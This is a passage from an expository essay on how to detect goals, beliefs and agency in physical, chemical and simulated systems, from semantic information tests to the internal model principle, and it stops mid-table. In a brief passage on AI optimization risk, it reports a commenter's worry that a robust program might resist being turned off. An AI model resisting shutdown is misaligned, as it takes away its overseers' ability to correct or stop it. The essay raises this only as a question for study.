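All these experiments damage the candidate or alter its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test that removes only the correlation between the two. They want to measure what they call semantic information, the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to continue existing.

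Let x₀ be the system's starting state and y₀ the environment's. The test replaces their joint distribution with the product of their separate distributions:

p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀).

The same systems and environments occur as often as before, but knowing one no longer says anything about the other. The investigator runs the actual and scrambled versions for a time τ and compares how well the system has survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival, or viability, by negative entropy, V = −S, where S = −Σ p log₂ p over the system's possible states. They choose it because living states are a tiny fraction of all the ways a body's atoms could be arranged, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. The value of the information is

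ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = S(scrambled) − S(actual).

They illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be in much the same condition an hour later. But birds that have stored food and remember where it is are more likely to die if they are moved to random forests, because their memories no longer match where the food is. The test therefore separates birds from things that persist passively, such as rocks, and from hurricanes, which need a flow of energy but no information about where they are.

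For example, suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a system starts with a correct record of which side it is on. The system lives if it goes to the food and dies otherwise. Being alive counts as one state, and being dead counts as 1,024 equally likely states. In the actual version every system lives, so S = 0. After the record is scrambled, half of the systems die and S = 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, so the record is worth 6 bits.

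With about a million dead states instead of 1,024, the same record would be worth 11 bits, although half the systems would still die. The record's value therefore depends partly on how disordered dead systems are. One could instead measure the probability that the system is still in its viability region, which falls from 1 to ½ in both cases. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider this but point out that investigators often can't specify the region. They also concede that low entropy does not guarantee that a system has kept its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

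Partial scrambling can show which information matters. In their computer model, food is at one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle has a correct record of which one. The agent heads for the recorded place and eats if it comes within one place of the food. The record contains log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. If the food is at one of the three middle places, the agent can eat immediately, so scrambling the differences between those places has no effect on survival. The information that remains is

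0.6 × log₂(5/3) + 0.4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits,

which is the amount of semantic information. Scrambling the whole record makes the agent miss the food in 24% of cases. It reduces viability by 22.1 bits, a large figure because the model gives death a very high entropy.

ΔV can also be negative. A bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better if its information were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as an advantage of the measure, because it can then account for systems that misrepresent their environment.

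The test can, however, give a positive result for objects that do nothing. Suppose half the objects in a sample are ice cubes in freezers and the other half are stones on sunny walls. Scrambling puts half the ice cubes in the sun, where they melt, so the correlation between object and place has a positive value, even though the ice cubes neither acquired nor used it. This happens because the sample mixes two kinds of object. If it contained only ice cubes in freezers, there would be no correlation to scramble.

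Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second version for information that a system acquires over time, such as a bacterium's repeated measurements of a chemical gradient. It leaves the starting states unchanged and scrambles the environment's influence on the system at each step. Both versions require the investigator to choose the boundary of the system, the time τ and the starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the choices that give the most semantic information, and treating a system as more of an agent the more semantic information it has. This would turn the test into a method for finding agents, but they leave that for future work. Given the ice cube example, a search over starting distributions would probably need some safeguard against correlations that someone else arranged.

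### Droplets, and changing what the candidate needs

Physical systems can also respond in ways that resemble an organism's behaviour. *Transport of Live Cells Under Sterile Conditions Using a Chemotactic Droplet* (2018) describes a droplet of decanol, an oily alcohol, in a dish of decanoate solution. When the experimenters added salt at one side, the droplet moved towards it, averaging about half a millimetre per second over eight tracked runs. This looks much like a bacterium swimming towards food, but the droplet does not need to reach the salt to remain a droplet.

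It matters what makes a droplet move. Hanczyc's review *Droplets* (2014) compares a droplet with no reactive chemistry to a ball rolling down a hill. An outside gradient in surface tension moves it, and it stops when it reaches the state of lowest energy. Other droplets carry their own fuel or catalyst. In one experiment, a nitrobenzene droplet contained a fuel that reacts with alkaline water to produce molecules that change the surface tension. The reaction is fastest on the side where the water is most alkaline. The droplet's surface flows away from that side, which drives the droplet towards more alkaline water, where the reaction is even faster.

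Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, uses a computer model to examine whether such droplets preserve themselves. His candidate consists of the surface reaction, the flow it causes and the resulting motion, which support one another and would stop without fuel. He excludes the oil, which is as passively stable as a rock. The processes count as self-preserving only if they change how they interact with their surroundings in a way that tends to prolong their existence.

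The model of the laboratory droplet failed this requirement. Droplets free to move went to more alkaline water, used up their fuel and stopped sooner than droplets Egbert held in place. Both made essentially the same total amount of product.

Egbert then let the droplets absorb more fuel from the dish, with fuel most plentiful on one side and alkalinity highest on the other. The free droplets now made more product than the fixed ones, and Egbert takes this as support for calling the behaviour self-preserving. But the fixed droplets also kept reacting, and the free droplets' higher output doesn't show that they last longer. When the dish could run out of supplies, a free droplet moved back and forth between the two sides until it was short of fuel and surrounded by areas it had already depleted.

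Egbert has stronger evidence that the movement responds to the reaction's needs. He varied how quickly the droplet could absorb fuel without changing the dish. When absorption was slow, the droplet came to rest nearer the fuel. When absorption was fast enough that fuel no longer limited the reaction, the droplet went to the most alkaline water.

Biologists use a similar test on bacteria. If a mutant that can no longer digest a substance still swims towards it, the bacterium must be responding to the substance itself rather than to the state of its metabolism. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell would fail this test, because its movements depend only on the food around it.

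The simulated droplet passes the test without any sensor for fuel or alkalinity. It moves towards whichever side has the faster reaction, whatever the reason for the difference. This is also why the droplets that could not refuel moved to where their fuel ran out soonest.

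## Whether an attractor is a goal

Egbert's simulated droplet settles in the most alkaline water in its dish if it can absorb fuel quickly enough. An observer might say that reaching this water is the droplet's goal. That would be literally true on the simplest theory of goals, in which a goal is just an attractor. If that theory is right, an investigator who finds an agent's attractor knows what the agent is aiming at.

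### The cybernetic theory of purpose

Goals have been an awkward subject for science because they lie in the future, whereas causes come before their effects. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* explains that, to a scientist in the Newtonian tradition, it seems almost mystical that a state that does not yet exist could influence the present.

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a solution. They identified purposeful behaviour with negative feedback, in which a system responds to the difference between its present state and a target by reducing that difference. The difference exists in the present, so the behaviour does not need a future cause. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) attributes the growth of philosophers' interest in goals from the 1940s onwards partly to the rise of cybernetic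 systems in industry.

An ordinary physical law can also seem to refer to the future. The equation for the ball in the bowl, dy/dt = −(y − 3), gives the ball's velocity in terms of its distance from the place where it will end up. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy counted this pattern as one of four kinds of directed process, according to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy’s “General Systemology”*. Such events can be described as if they depended on their final state, although the ball's velocity depends only on the slope beneath it.

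Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in the 1970s developed the cybernetic idea into a general theory, which Okasha (2022) reconstructs in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Nagel held that whether a person, animal or machine is goal-directed depends on how its parts are organised. He denied that every goal must be one that a mind intends, because a tadpole develops into a frog without anything like a desire to do so. He also rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's theory that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an evolved program, since the knee jerk is a programmed reflex but does not seem to have a goal.

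Nagel's theory relies on two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. His example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If drinking or sweating changes it, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, so Nagel excluded it with a third condition, "orthogonality", which requires the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another.

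### Why philosophers lost interest

Okasha attributes the later loss of interest partly to circumstances. Cybernetics became less prominent, and philosophers who wanted to analyse scientific language concentrated on functions because biologists talk about the functions of traits much more than about goals.

Also, nobody managed to produce a version of the theory that excluded the marble, identified a single goal for each process, and explained how a system can pursue a goal it never reaches. Sometimes the goal does not exist, as when a salmon heads for the stream where it was born after the stream has dried up.

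Identifying a single goal is hard because many quantities settle down together. For example, some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. This keeps the light around them roughly constant, along with anything else that varies with the light. The philosopher Larry Wright suggested experimenting with artificial lamps, which can change the light and leave the rest alone. He concluded that the goal is constant light, although the benefit to the plankton comes from something else. (Wright thought the benefit was a steady oxygen supply, whereas Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators.)

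Okasha also doubts that the processes philosophers call goal-directed have much in common. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream, and people may group the two only because each reminds them of a person pursuing an aim. He concludes that goal-directedness is a real property only if these processes share some internal mechanism, most plausibly an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about.

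### Goals as far-from-equilibrium attractors

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), the cybernetician Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, one that lasts only while energy or material flows through the system. He argues that this explains all the features earlier writers had used to define goal-directedness, without requiring conscious intention.

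The network of two chemicals, in which b makes more of itself from an inflow of a, shows how the explanation works. With an inflow of 2, it obeys

da/dt = 2 − a − ab, db/dt = (a − 1)b.

Every starting state that contains some b leads to a = 1 and b = 1.

| Feature | How it follows from the attractor |
|---|---|
| Equifinality: many starts, one end | Any start with some b is in the basin |
| Plasticity: different routes | From a = 3 and b = 0.1, a falls at first and b rises; from a = 0.2 and b = 3, a rises at first and b falls |
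| Persistence: recovery from disturbance | A disturbance that leaves some b is just another start in the basin |
| Negative feedback: deviations lead to their own correction | Extra b uses up a, and the shortage of a slows the making of b |
| Concerted action: the parts work together | When a = 1, b has no tendency to change whatever its amount, so it can return to 1 only because a changes first |

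Heylighen emphasises that the corrections happen automatically as long as the system stays in the same basin. But they apply to changes in the system's state, not necessarily to lasting changes in its conditions. If the decay coefficient of the self-making chemical falls from 3 to 2, its concentration settles at 3.41 instead of 3, and production rises from 36 to 46.6. So the chemical doesn't regulate either quantity the way a mammal regulates the water content of its blood. If the chemical has a goal, it is probably only to remain present.

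*What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) also identifies the goal of a process with the stable end state it leads to. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) offers two formal conditions to capture the idea that a goal is an attractor. An individual that enters its goal state must stay there forever, and the rule that assigns its goal must keep assigning the same one. These conditions don't require an individual outside its goal state to move towards it. A ball on a flat table would satisfy them if the rule assigned it the goal of being wherever it already was.

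*The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, from Heylighen's research group, the Center Leo Apostel, goes further and describes all chemical organizations as "goal-directed at self-maintenance" from the moment they exist, including fragile ones that the slightest disturbance would destroy. This conflicts with the attractor theory, because the self-making chemical is an organization even at its unstable concentration of 1.

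### What the trajectories cannot show

The ball in the bowl also approaches one state from many, and returns to it after a push. On the basin of 3, the self-making chemical has the same arrangement of trajectories as the ball. This means that a continuous and reversible relabelling of states maps the trajectories of one system onto those of the other, preserving their direction but not necessarily their speed.

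To show this, replace the concentration x, which is above 1 everywhere in the basin, with a new label

z = 3 + ln[(x − 1)/2].

As x runs from 1 to infinity, z runs along the whole line, and the attractor at x = 3 keeps the label 3. Applying the chemical's equation, dx/dt = −x(x − 1)(x − 3), gives

dz/dt = −s (z − 3), where s = x(x − 3) / ln[(x − 1)/2].

The factor s is positive throughout the basin. (At x = 3 the fraction becomes 0/0, but its limit is 6.)

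| Concentration x | New label z | Speed factor s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −2.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 14.4 |

On a clock that runs s times as fast as an ordinary one, the equation becomes dz/dτ = −(z − 3), the same as the ball's.

Near the attractor, the relabelling is unnecessary because the chemical obeys dx/dt ≈ −6(x − 3), the equation of a ball in a bowl of the same shape but six times as steep. An experimenter who changed the concentration only slightly would have no reason to suspect that the chemical was producing itself.

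A criterion that uses only the arrangement of trajectories must therefore classify the chemical and the ball the same way. Either both have goals, or the criterion needs other information. Nagel thought the first option was hopeless because the concept of a goal would then apply to nearly every process and would not distinguish anything.

Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992). He considers six conditions that might exclude marbles and pendulums from counting as goal-directed, and finds that none works. Several of these conditions are based on Nagel's idea of independent variables.

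| Proposed extra condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum passes if it hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
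| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring ones | Most real regulators fail, because their job is to balance the two |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system's own structure creates | A marble passes, because the balance disappears if somebody smashes the bowl |
| The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if somebody adds enough machinery to it |

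These failures go beyond the equivalence between the chemical and the ball, because most of Bedau's conditions concern the causes of the movement as well as the trajectories. They still count pendulums as goal-directed or exclude kidneys. He concludes that making a system more complicated does not give it a goal.

### Requiring distance from equilibrium

Heylighen's definition separates the ball from the chemical, because only the chemical needs a continual supply of material. Cool and colleagues quote him saying that the ball's return does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

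But a table-tennis ball hovering in an upward jet of air passes his test. It returns to the middle of the jet after a gentle push, and it stays there only while the fan uses power. Its position is therefore a far-from-equilibrium attractor, yet few people would say that the ball wants to be there. The tank with a steady inflow also passes, although the chemical in it does nothing to maintain itself.

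Busseniers and colleagues, including Heylighen, suggest another useful contrast. A leaf goes wherever the wind blows it, whereas a goal-directed system has to choose its direction, or at least appear to. They look for this in circular causality, where a system's output feeds back into its input. The self-making chemical has such a loop and the steady inflow does not. On this account, the loop distinguishes the two systems, and distance from equilibrium only accompanies it. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also treats distance from equilibrium as insufficient. In its account, goals arise by degrees when a far-from-equilibrium system gains reliable information about its environment and uses it to control its own survival.

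The results of such physical tests also depend on what the investigator includes in the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) requires a system's entropy to fall, meaning that many possible starting states lead to few final ones, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. It argues that whether a physical system counts as goal-directed can depend on what the observer defines as the agent. The ball in the bowl passes the test if its state is only its position, but not if the state includes the atoms warmed by friction.

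### What basin geometry could measure

Cool and colleagues object that the far-from-equilibrium condition excludes their creatures in Lenia, a world with no obvious energy variable. They propose that a creature's goal is perhaps to keep its shape, and they call its recovery partly equifinal because its heading can change. If the attractor is the goal, the heading is not part of the goal, and turning away from a mask is one of several ways to satisfy the same goal.

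They suggest that the geometry of the attractor and its basin might be enough to measure goal-directedness. Such a measure should not depend on how the investigator labels the states. In the tank, for example, the distance from the attractor to the edge of the basin is 2 if the label is x, 0.73 if it is √x, and infinite if it is z. More quantities survive as the permitted changes become more restricted:

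| Permitted change | What also survives |
|---|---|
| Any continuous and reversible relabelling, with a clock whose speed varies between states | The number of attractors, their dimensions, and which basins share a boundary |
| Any continuous and reversible relabelling, with an ordinary clock | The periods of cycles, and the time a state takes to reach a given set |
| Only smooth relabellings with smooth inverses, with an ordinary clock | The rates at which small displacements decay, such as the 6 in the chemical's equation |

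In general, none of these changes preserves distances, widths or volumes. They do preserve basin stability, as long as the investigator relabels the distribution of disturbances along with the states, but basin stability then depends on the disturbances as well as the dynamics.

This is fairly good news for the proposal. The dimension of the attractor, which Cool and colleagues mention, stays the same under even the loosest relabelling of states, as does whether a disturbance leaves a creature with a new heading. The size of the turn is an angle on the grid, so it does not depend on the labels either. The idea that turns happen "close" to the edge of the basin is less secure, because closeness depends on the labels. Recovery time would be a better basis for this idea, provided the investigator fixes in advance which states count as recovered.

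However, no such measure can separate the self-making chemical from the ball on the two-dip track, because they obey the same equation. Cool and colleagues might not mind, because they want a continuous scale that includes both the ball in the bowl and the Lenia creatures. Such a scale also answers Nagel's complaint, since a property that everything has to some degree can still distinguish one thing from another. But anyone who thinks self-production matters to having a goal will need to look at the processes as well as the geometry.

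### Goals that an agent never reaches

The word "try" implies that failure is possible, as Babcock and McShea (2022) point out. A lion that always caught the gazelle would not need to try. A trajectory in an attractor's basin, by contrast, approaches the attractor by definition. If a disturbance moves the system into another basin, then under the attractor theory its goal changes, and it approaches the new goal just as reliably. Bedau makes a similar point about malfunction. A faulty regulator that holds the wrong temperature would count as a working regulator with an unusual goal.

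One reply is to ask where the system would have gone without obstacles. Suppose a ball rolls down from position 10 towards the bottom of its bowl at 3 but stops against a peg at 4. The attractor is now 4 for any start above the peg, but removing the peg shows that the ball was heading for 3. In this sense a system can fail to reach its goal, but the test applies to balls as easily as to lions. It also requires the investigator to decide what counts as an obstacle. The bottom of the bowl stops the ball too, so if it counted as an obstacle, the ball's goal would be further down.

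Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), instead treat goals as transient attractors, which appear and disappear as an agent's activity changes. A simple model uses a second variable g for the current target:

dx/dt = −(x − g).

While g stays at 3, x approaches 3 just as the ball does. If x starts at 10 and g changes to 0 after one unit of time, x passes through 3 about 0.62 units later and continues toward 0. The system had the goal of reaching 3 but lost it before x reached 3. In the full state space of x and g together, 3 was never an attractor, so an investigator who looked only for permanent attractors would miss that goal.

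Barandiaran and Rama set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

1. Something starts an action and ties it to a particular goal.
2. The agent adjusts the action to compensate for disturbances, or tries another strategy.
3. The action ends in a way that makes sense given the goal. The agent may register success and move on, or abandon the goal coherently. If it has not succeeded, it may also persist.

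The ball in the bowl does not meet these requirements, because the slope never stops pulling it towards the same place. The self-making chemical fails for a similar reason. A thermostat comes closer, because it might start the heating at 18 degrees, run it for longer on a cold day and stop it at 20, which looks like a beginning, an adjustment and a successful end. So if the three requirements concerned only the pattern of behaviour, some simple machines would meet them.

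Barandiaran and Rama avoid this by tying goals to self-maintenance. Performing a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, which they compare to water deepening the riverbed that channels it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a large web of interdependent habits can have its own conditions for survival. Goals belong to this web, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones, and an error is a breakdown in the coordination between them.

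Their main example is a mistake infants make. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy at place A watches an adult hide it at place B, and then reaches for A again. If the goal were whatever the movement converged on, the infant would have succeeded, because the hand arrived at A. The reach is an error only in relation to another goal, getting the toy, and the habit of reaching for A is no longer coordinated with that goal.

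This answers the objection about failure well, but it makes goals harder to find. The investigator has to identify what corresponds to g, and cannot do so from the equation for x if g is hidden. The answer also does not apply to survival in the same way, because an organism cannot complete survival and move on. Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat self-maintenance as what the nested goals ultimately serve.

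### Death is an attractor too

If the self-making chemical starts at any concentration below 1, the tank ends up empty. If attractors are goals, a tank at 0.9 has the goal of becoming empty. By the same reasoning, organisms would have the goal of dying, because they all eventually die and none recovers. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) observes that death is an organism's only true equilibrium.

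This observation helps explain the appeal of Heylighen's condition, which excludes death as well as the ball in the bowl. But some kinds of death are not equilibria. When the inflow to the network of two chemicals is too low, b dies out while a keeps flowing in and decaying. The state without b is a far-from-equilibrium attractor, so by Heylighen's definition the extinction of b would be the system's goal.

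One way to avoid this is to specify whose goal it is. For Mossio and Bich (2017), the goal of a biological organisation is its own conditions of existence. In the network, the goal of b's self-production would then be a state in which b continues to exist, even when the inflow is too low for any such state to last. Convergence would no longer define the goal, so a system could have a goal it cannot reach. Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field makes this kind of norm a matter of degree by measuring how much a failing metabolism's food supply would have to improve for it to survive.

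Survival norms fit some goals badly. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. Their journey is a standard example of goal-directed behaviour, but it does not help the individual fish survive. A defender of survival norms could say that the relevant organisation is the lineage rather than the fish, but an investigator would then need a separate reason for choosing the lineage.

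Bedau doubts that persistence is enough to establish that anything is good for a system. He thinks equilibrium systems are not goal-directed because their behaviour does not benefit anything. Suppose an animal's organ of balance consisted of something like a marble in a bowl. The marble would move just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its return to the middle would help the animal, so it would be part of a goal-directed system. Whether a movement serves a goal therefore cannot depend only on its own dynamics.

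Bedau holds that a beneficiary must be something that can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else thinks of it. He counts plants as beneficiaries, but not the vortex in a draining bath. The vortex needs a continual supply of water to keep going, but he denies that the water is good for it. He acknowledges that explaining the difference would require a theory of value, which he does not provide.

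The disagreement is about whether some form of self-maintenance is enough to give a system interests. If it is, the self-making chemical and perhaps the glider have interests in a very minimal sense. If it isn't, the investigator needs something that tests for attractors or self-maintenance can't supply. The first view is more useful in an unfamiliar world, where nobody can say in advance which things are like plants and which are like vortices, but it means attributing goals to things that most people would say have none.

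### Reserving agency for anticipation

In June 2026, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, proposed to accept widespread goal-directedness but to require more for agency. They consider a return to an attractor too permissive as a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show it, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. A thermostat's norm comes from its designer or user, and a cell's from the organisation that keeps the cell alive. They distinguish four conditions that other theories often run together:

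| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes, while exchanging material with its surroundings |
| Goal-directedness | It maintains or reaches an organisation that supports its survival |
| Agency | It adjusts its dealings with its environment in anticipation of possible futures, using its own internal organisation |
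| Open-endedness | It can rebuild the variables and norms that define its future survival |

López-Díaz and Gershenson derive these distinctions from a diagram of how a cell makes and assembles its own parts. Deleting particular relations from the diagram produces weaker kinds of organisation. Some of these contain others, but some cannot be ranked, so they warn against reading the four conditions as successive stages of evolution. They also add time to the diagram, because the parts of a cell act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. A cell has to replace a part before its loss becomes fatal, and they argue that this kind of organisation gives rise to a primitive form of anticipation.

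The organism that behaves like a damped spring shows why acting early can matter. Starting at rest at u = 1, it survives if it pushes upwards throughout the first swing. If it waits to push until u has fallen to its normal value of 0, u reaches −0.65, and the organism dies because the fatal limit is −0.6. The early push opposes the return to normal while u is still too high, which helps only because of the swing that follows.

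That push doesn't require anticipation. An organism that followed the much simpler rule of always pushing against the direction in which u was moving would also push upwards from the beginning. Successful early action is therefore not enough to establish agency in López-Díaz and Gershenson's sense, just as a successful return was not enough to establish a goal. They propose a set of measurable signatures for anticipation and the other conditions, but describe the set as provisional.

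Beni and Friston (2024) also connect agency with time, but they distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by degree, using the "temporal thickness" of a system's generative model (its model of how its sensations come about). A system with a thicker model can take more of the future into account, and so can plan. López-Díaz and Gershenson are more cautious about such models and treat them as tools for describing a system whose organisation the investigator has already established. To use Beni and Friston's measure on an unfamiliar pattern, an investigator would need a way to tell whether the pattern contains a model.

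## Looking for goals, beliefs and models beyond the attractor

Mapping a candidate's attractor, its limits and its responses shows what the candidate does in one world. People also expect an agent to cope with many different worlds, and to do so by forming beliefs about the one it is in. Investigators can test for both abilities, but testing for beliefs depends more on the observer's choices.

### One agent in many worlds

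In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy argued that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. (Flint's retargetability concerns a change of target, whereas this condition concerns a change of world.)

Part of the condition can be expressed in the mathematics of attractors. Let w label the world, and suppose it never changes, so w(t+1) = w(t). Each value of w is then a separate slice of a larger state space. Steering a class of worlds means having a basin of attraction that extends across many slices. Learning also requires the agent's internal state to come to depend on w, and its later actions to depend on that state.

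An ordinary thermostat switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20. It keeps large rooms and draughty rooms near 20, as long as the heater is strong enough and the air outside is colder than 20, so it steers a class of worlds. If an electrician connects it to a cooler instead, it switches the cooler on below 20 degrees, and the room gets colder still. No rule that uses only the present temperature can work for both devices, because a cold room needs the heater on but the cooler off.

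The thermostat can solve the problem with one bit of memory, stored in a reversing switch that it flips whenever the temperature has moved away from 20 for ten minutes. The room then ends up near 20 with either machine, and the position of the switch shows which machine is connected. An investigator can test whether this record matters by flipping the switch by hand, which sends the temperature the wrong way for ten minutes before it recovers. By Kosoy's wording, this thermostat has learned which of two worlds it is in, so the condition is a matter of degree and depends on the class of worlds.

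The bacterium *E. coli* is a mixed case. It turns when food seems to be decreasing, which works wherever the food is. To detect a decrease, the cell needs a memory of earlier concentrations, and this memory affects its next movement. But the memory lasts only seconds, and the preference for a particular food chemical is built in, so the cell can't learn what is good for it. If an experimenter mixed the chemical with a poison, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards the mixture.

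Kosoy cares about learning because it distinguishes the risks specific to AI from other risks. Pandemics, runaway global warming and vacuum collapse in a particle accelerator would all count as "optimization risks", since each process tends towards an outcome, but they need very different solutions. Flint had argued that optimizing systems are a wider class than goal-directed agents, and that the whole class deserves attention because such systems could reshape the world. Kosoy asked for an example of an AI that is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, because Flint's example, a tree, is not an AI. Kosoy agrees that systems nobody designed as agents can be dangerous, but thinks this is because agency arises easily in powerful systems.

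Another commenter on the essay suggested measuring a program's generality by the number and variety of tasks for which adding the program creates an optimizing system, and Flint liked the suggestion. The commenter also worried that a program robust enough to succeed at many tasks might resist people's attempts to turn it off. The proposed measure brings variation across worlds into Flint's framework without explicitly requiring learning. The two positions may still be close, since a program could hardly succeed at a wide enough range of tasks without learning, just as the thermostat needed its extra bit.

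### What a perfect regulator has to contain

The position of the reversing switch looks like a very small model of the world. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem applies only to good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, rather than to every good regulator.

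In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more precise result for linear systems, the internal model principle. Suppose a regulator eventually removes all error for every disturbance of a given kind, and still does so if the regulated system changes slightly. Then the regulator must respond to the error, and its feedback loop must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances.

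A regulator that cancels a constant disturbance shows what the copy is. Let x be a room's temperature minus its target, and let the weather add d degrees at every step. The controller removes u degrees, and it stores a running total m of past errors:

x(t+1) = x(t) + d − u(t), u(t) = m(t) + 2x(t), m(t+1) = m(t) + x(t).

If d = 3 and both x and m start at 0, the controller settles in two steps:

| Step | Error x | Stored total m | Degrees removed u |
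|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The error is also zero, and m equals d, after two steps from any other start. A controller that removes px degrees without using a stored total leaves a permanent error of 3/p. It is stable only if p is between 0 and 2, so this error is always above 1.5.

The disturbance follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t). When the error is zero, the stored total follows the same rule, m(t+1) = m(t), and this is the copy that the principle requires. If the disturbance instead alternates between 3 and −3, its rule is d(t+1) = −d(t), and the same controller's error ends up swinging between 6 and −6. A controller with u = m and m(t+1) = −m(t) + x(t) cancels the alternating disturbance in two steps, because its memory also changes sign at every step.

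Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham, which does not need linearity. It makes four assumptions:

1. The environment produces the disturbances, and neither the controller nor the thing it controls affects the environment.
2. From any start, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
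3. Once it is there, changes in the controller no longer depend on the thing it controls.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

It follows that there is a map ν from the environment's states onto the controller's states that respects the dynamics, meaning that applying ν and then stepping the controller gives the same result as stepping the environment and then applying ν. In the example, ν(d) = d.

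Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify. Without it, the controller still models the settled system as a whole, but not necessarily the environment on its own. The third assumption fails for many real controllers. If there is noise and the target is a range of values, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within it. Organisms are usually in this position, since survival requires keeping essential variables within limits but not at exact values.

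The principle also shows little about representation. The map ν belongs to an outside observer's description and is not a mechanism inside the controller. The stored total equals the disturbance because the error could not otherwise stay at zero. This equality does not show that the controller uses m as information about the weather in any way other than subtracting it.

### Regulators as reasoners

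Baltieri and colleagues connect this kind of model with beliefs by reading a controller in state m as believing that the environment is in one of the states that ν maps to m. They assign no probabilities to these possibilities. They prove that the beliefs change over time as a consistent reasoner's would, though this reasoner is unusual in that its beliefs in different states never overlap. It also ignores its observations, because a settled controller no longer responds to any. In the example, the controller adjusts to the weather during the first two steps, and the theorem applies only afterwards.

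Virgo and colleagues have a theorem that covers those steps as well. It starts with a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment, such as all those in which the error is at most 3. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty forward-invariant set R. The belief attributed to an agent in state a is then

{e : (a, e) is in R},

the set of environment states that can accompany a within R. They prove that R is forward-invariant exactly when these beliefs update consistently, provided that the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred.

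Suppose the disturbance is either 0 or 3, and the controller starts with x and m at 0. Let R contain only the joint states that then occur.

| Latest error and stored total | Belief attributed |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The disturbance is 0 or 3 |
| 3 and 0 | The disturbance is 3 |
| 0 and 3 | The disturbance is 3 |

If the disturbance is 0, the controller never leaves the first state. An ideal reasoner would rule out a disturbance of 3 after one step without an error, but this controller has no separate state to record that conclusion, which counts as forgetting under the theorem.

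If the good set is a viability region, any agent that can stay alive indefinitely from some starting state has beliefs about its environment in this sense. So does a doorstop that reliably holds a door open, though it has only one relevant state, so its attributed belief is always that the world is somewhere in R. By contrast, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. Having a model therefore doesn't show that something is an agent, although an investigator could ask how much the attributed beliefs vary with the candidate's state.

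### When a state can count as a belief

The same approach works with probabilities. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that changes state when it receives an input. To interpret it, an observer supplies two things:

- a map ψ, where ψ(h | y) is the probability that the machine in state y assigns to a hidden state h of the world;
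- a model κ, where κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that a world in state h moves to h′ and produces the input s.

The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs follow Bayes' theorem whenever the machine changes state. For a deterministic machine that goes from y to y′ on receiving s, this means

ψ(h′ | y′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y) / Σₕ Σₖ κ(k, s | h) ψ(h | y),

where h and k run over the hidden states. The condition applies only to inputs that the model treats as possible, because Bayes' theorem gives no answer for the others.

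A machine with two states, W and D, stores whether a rain sensor last read wet or dry. An observer might interpret the machine as having beliefs about the weather.

| Model of the weather | Model of the sensor | Belief in rain in W and in D |
|---|---|---|
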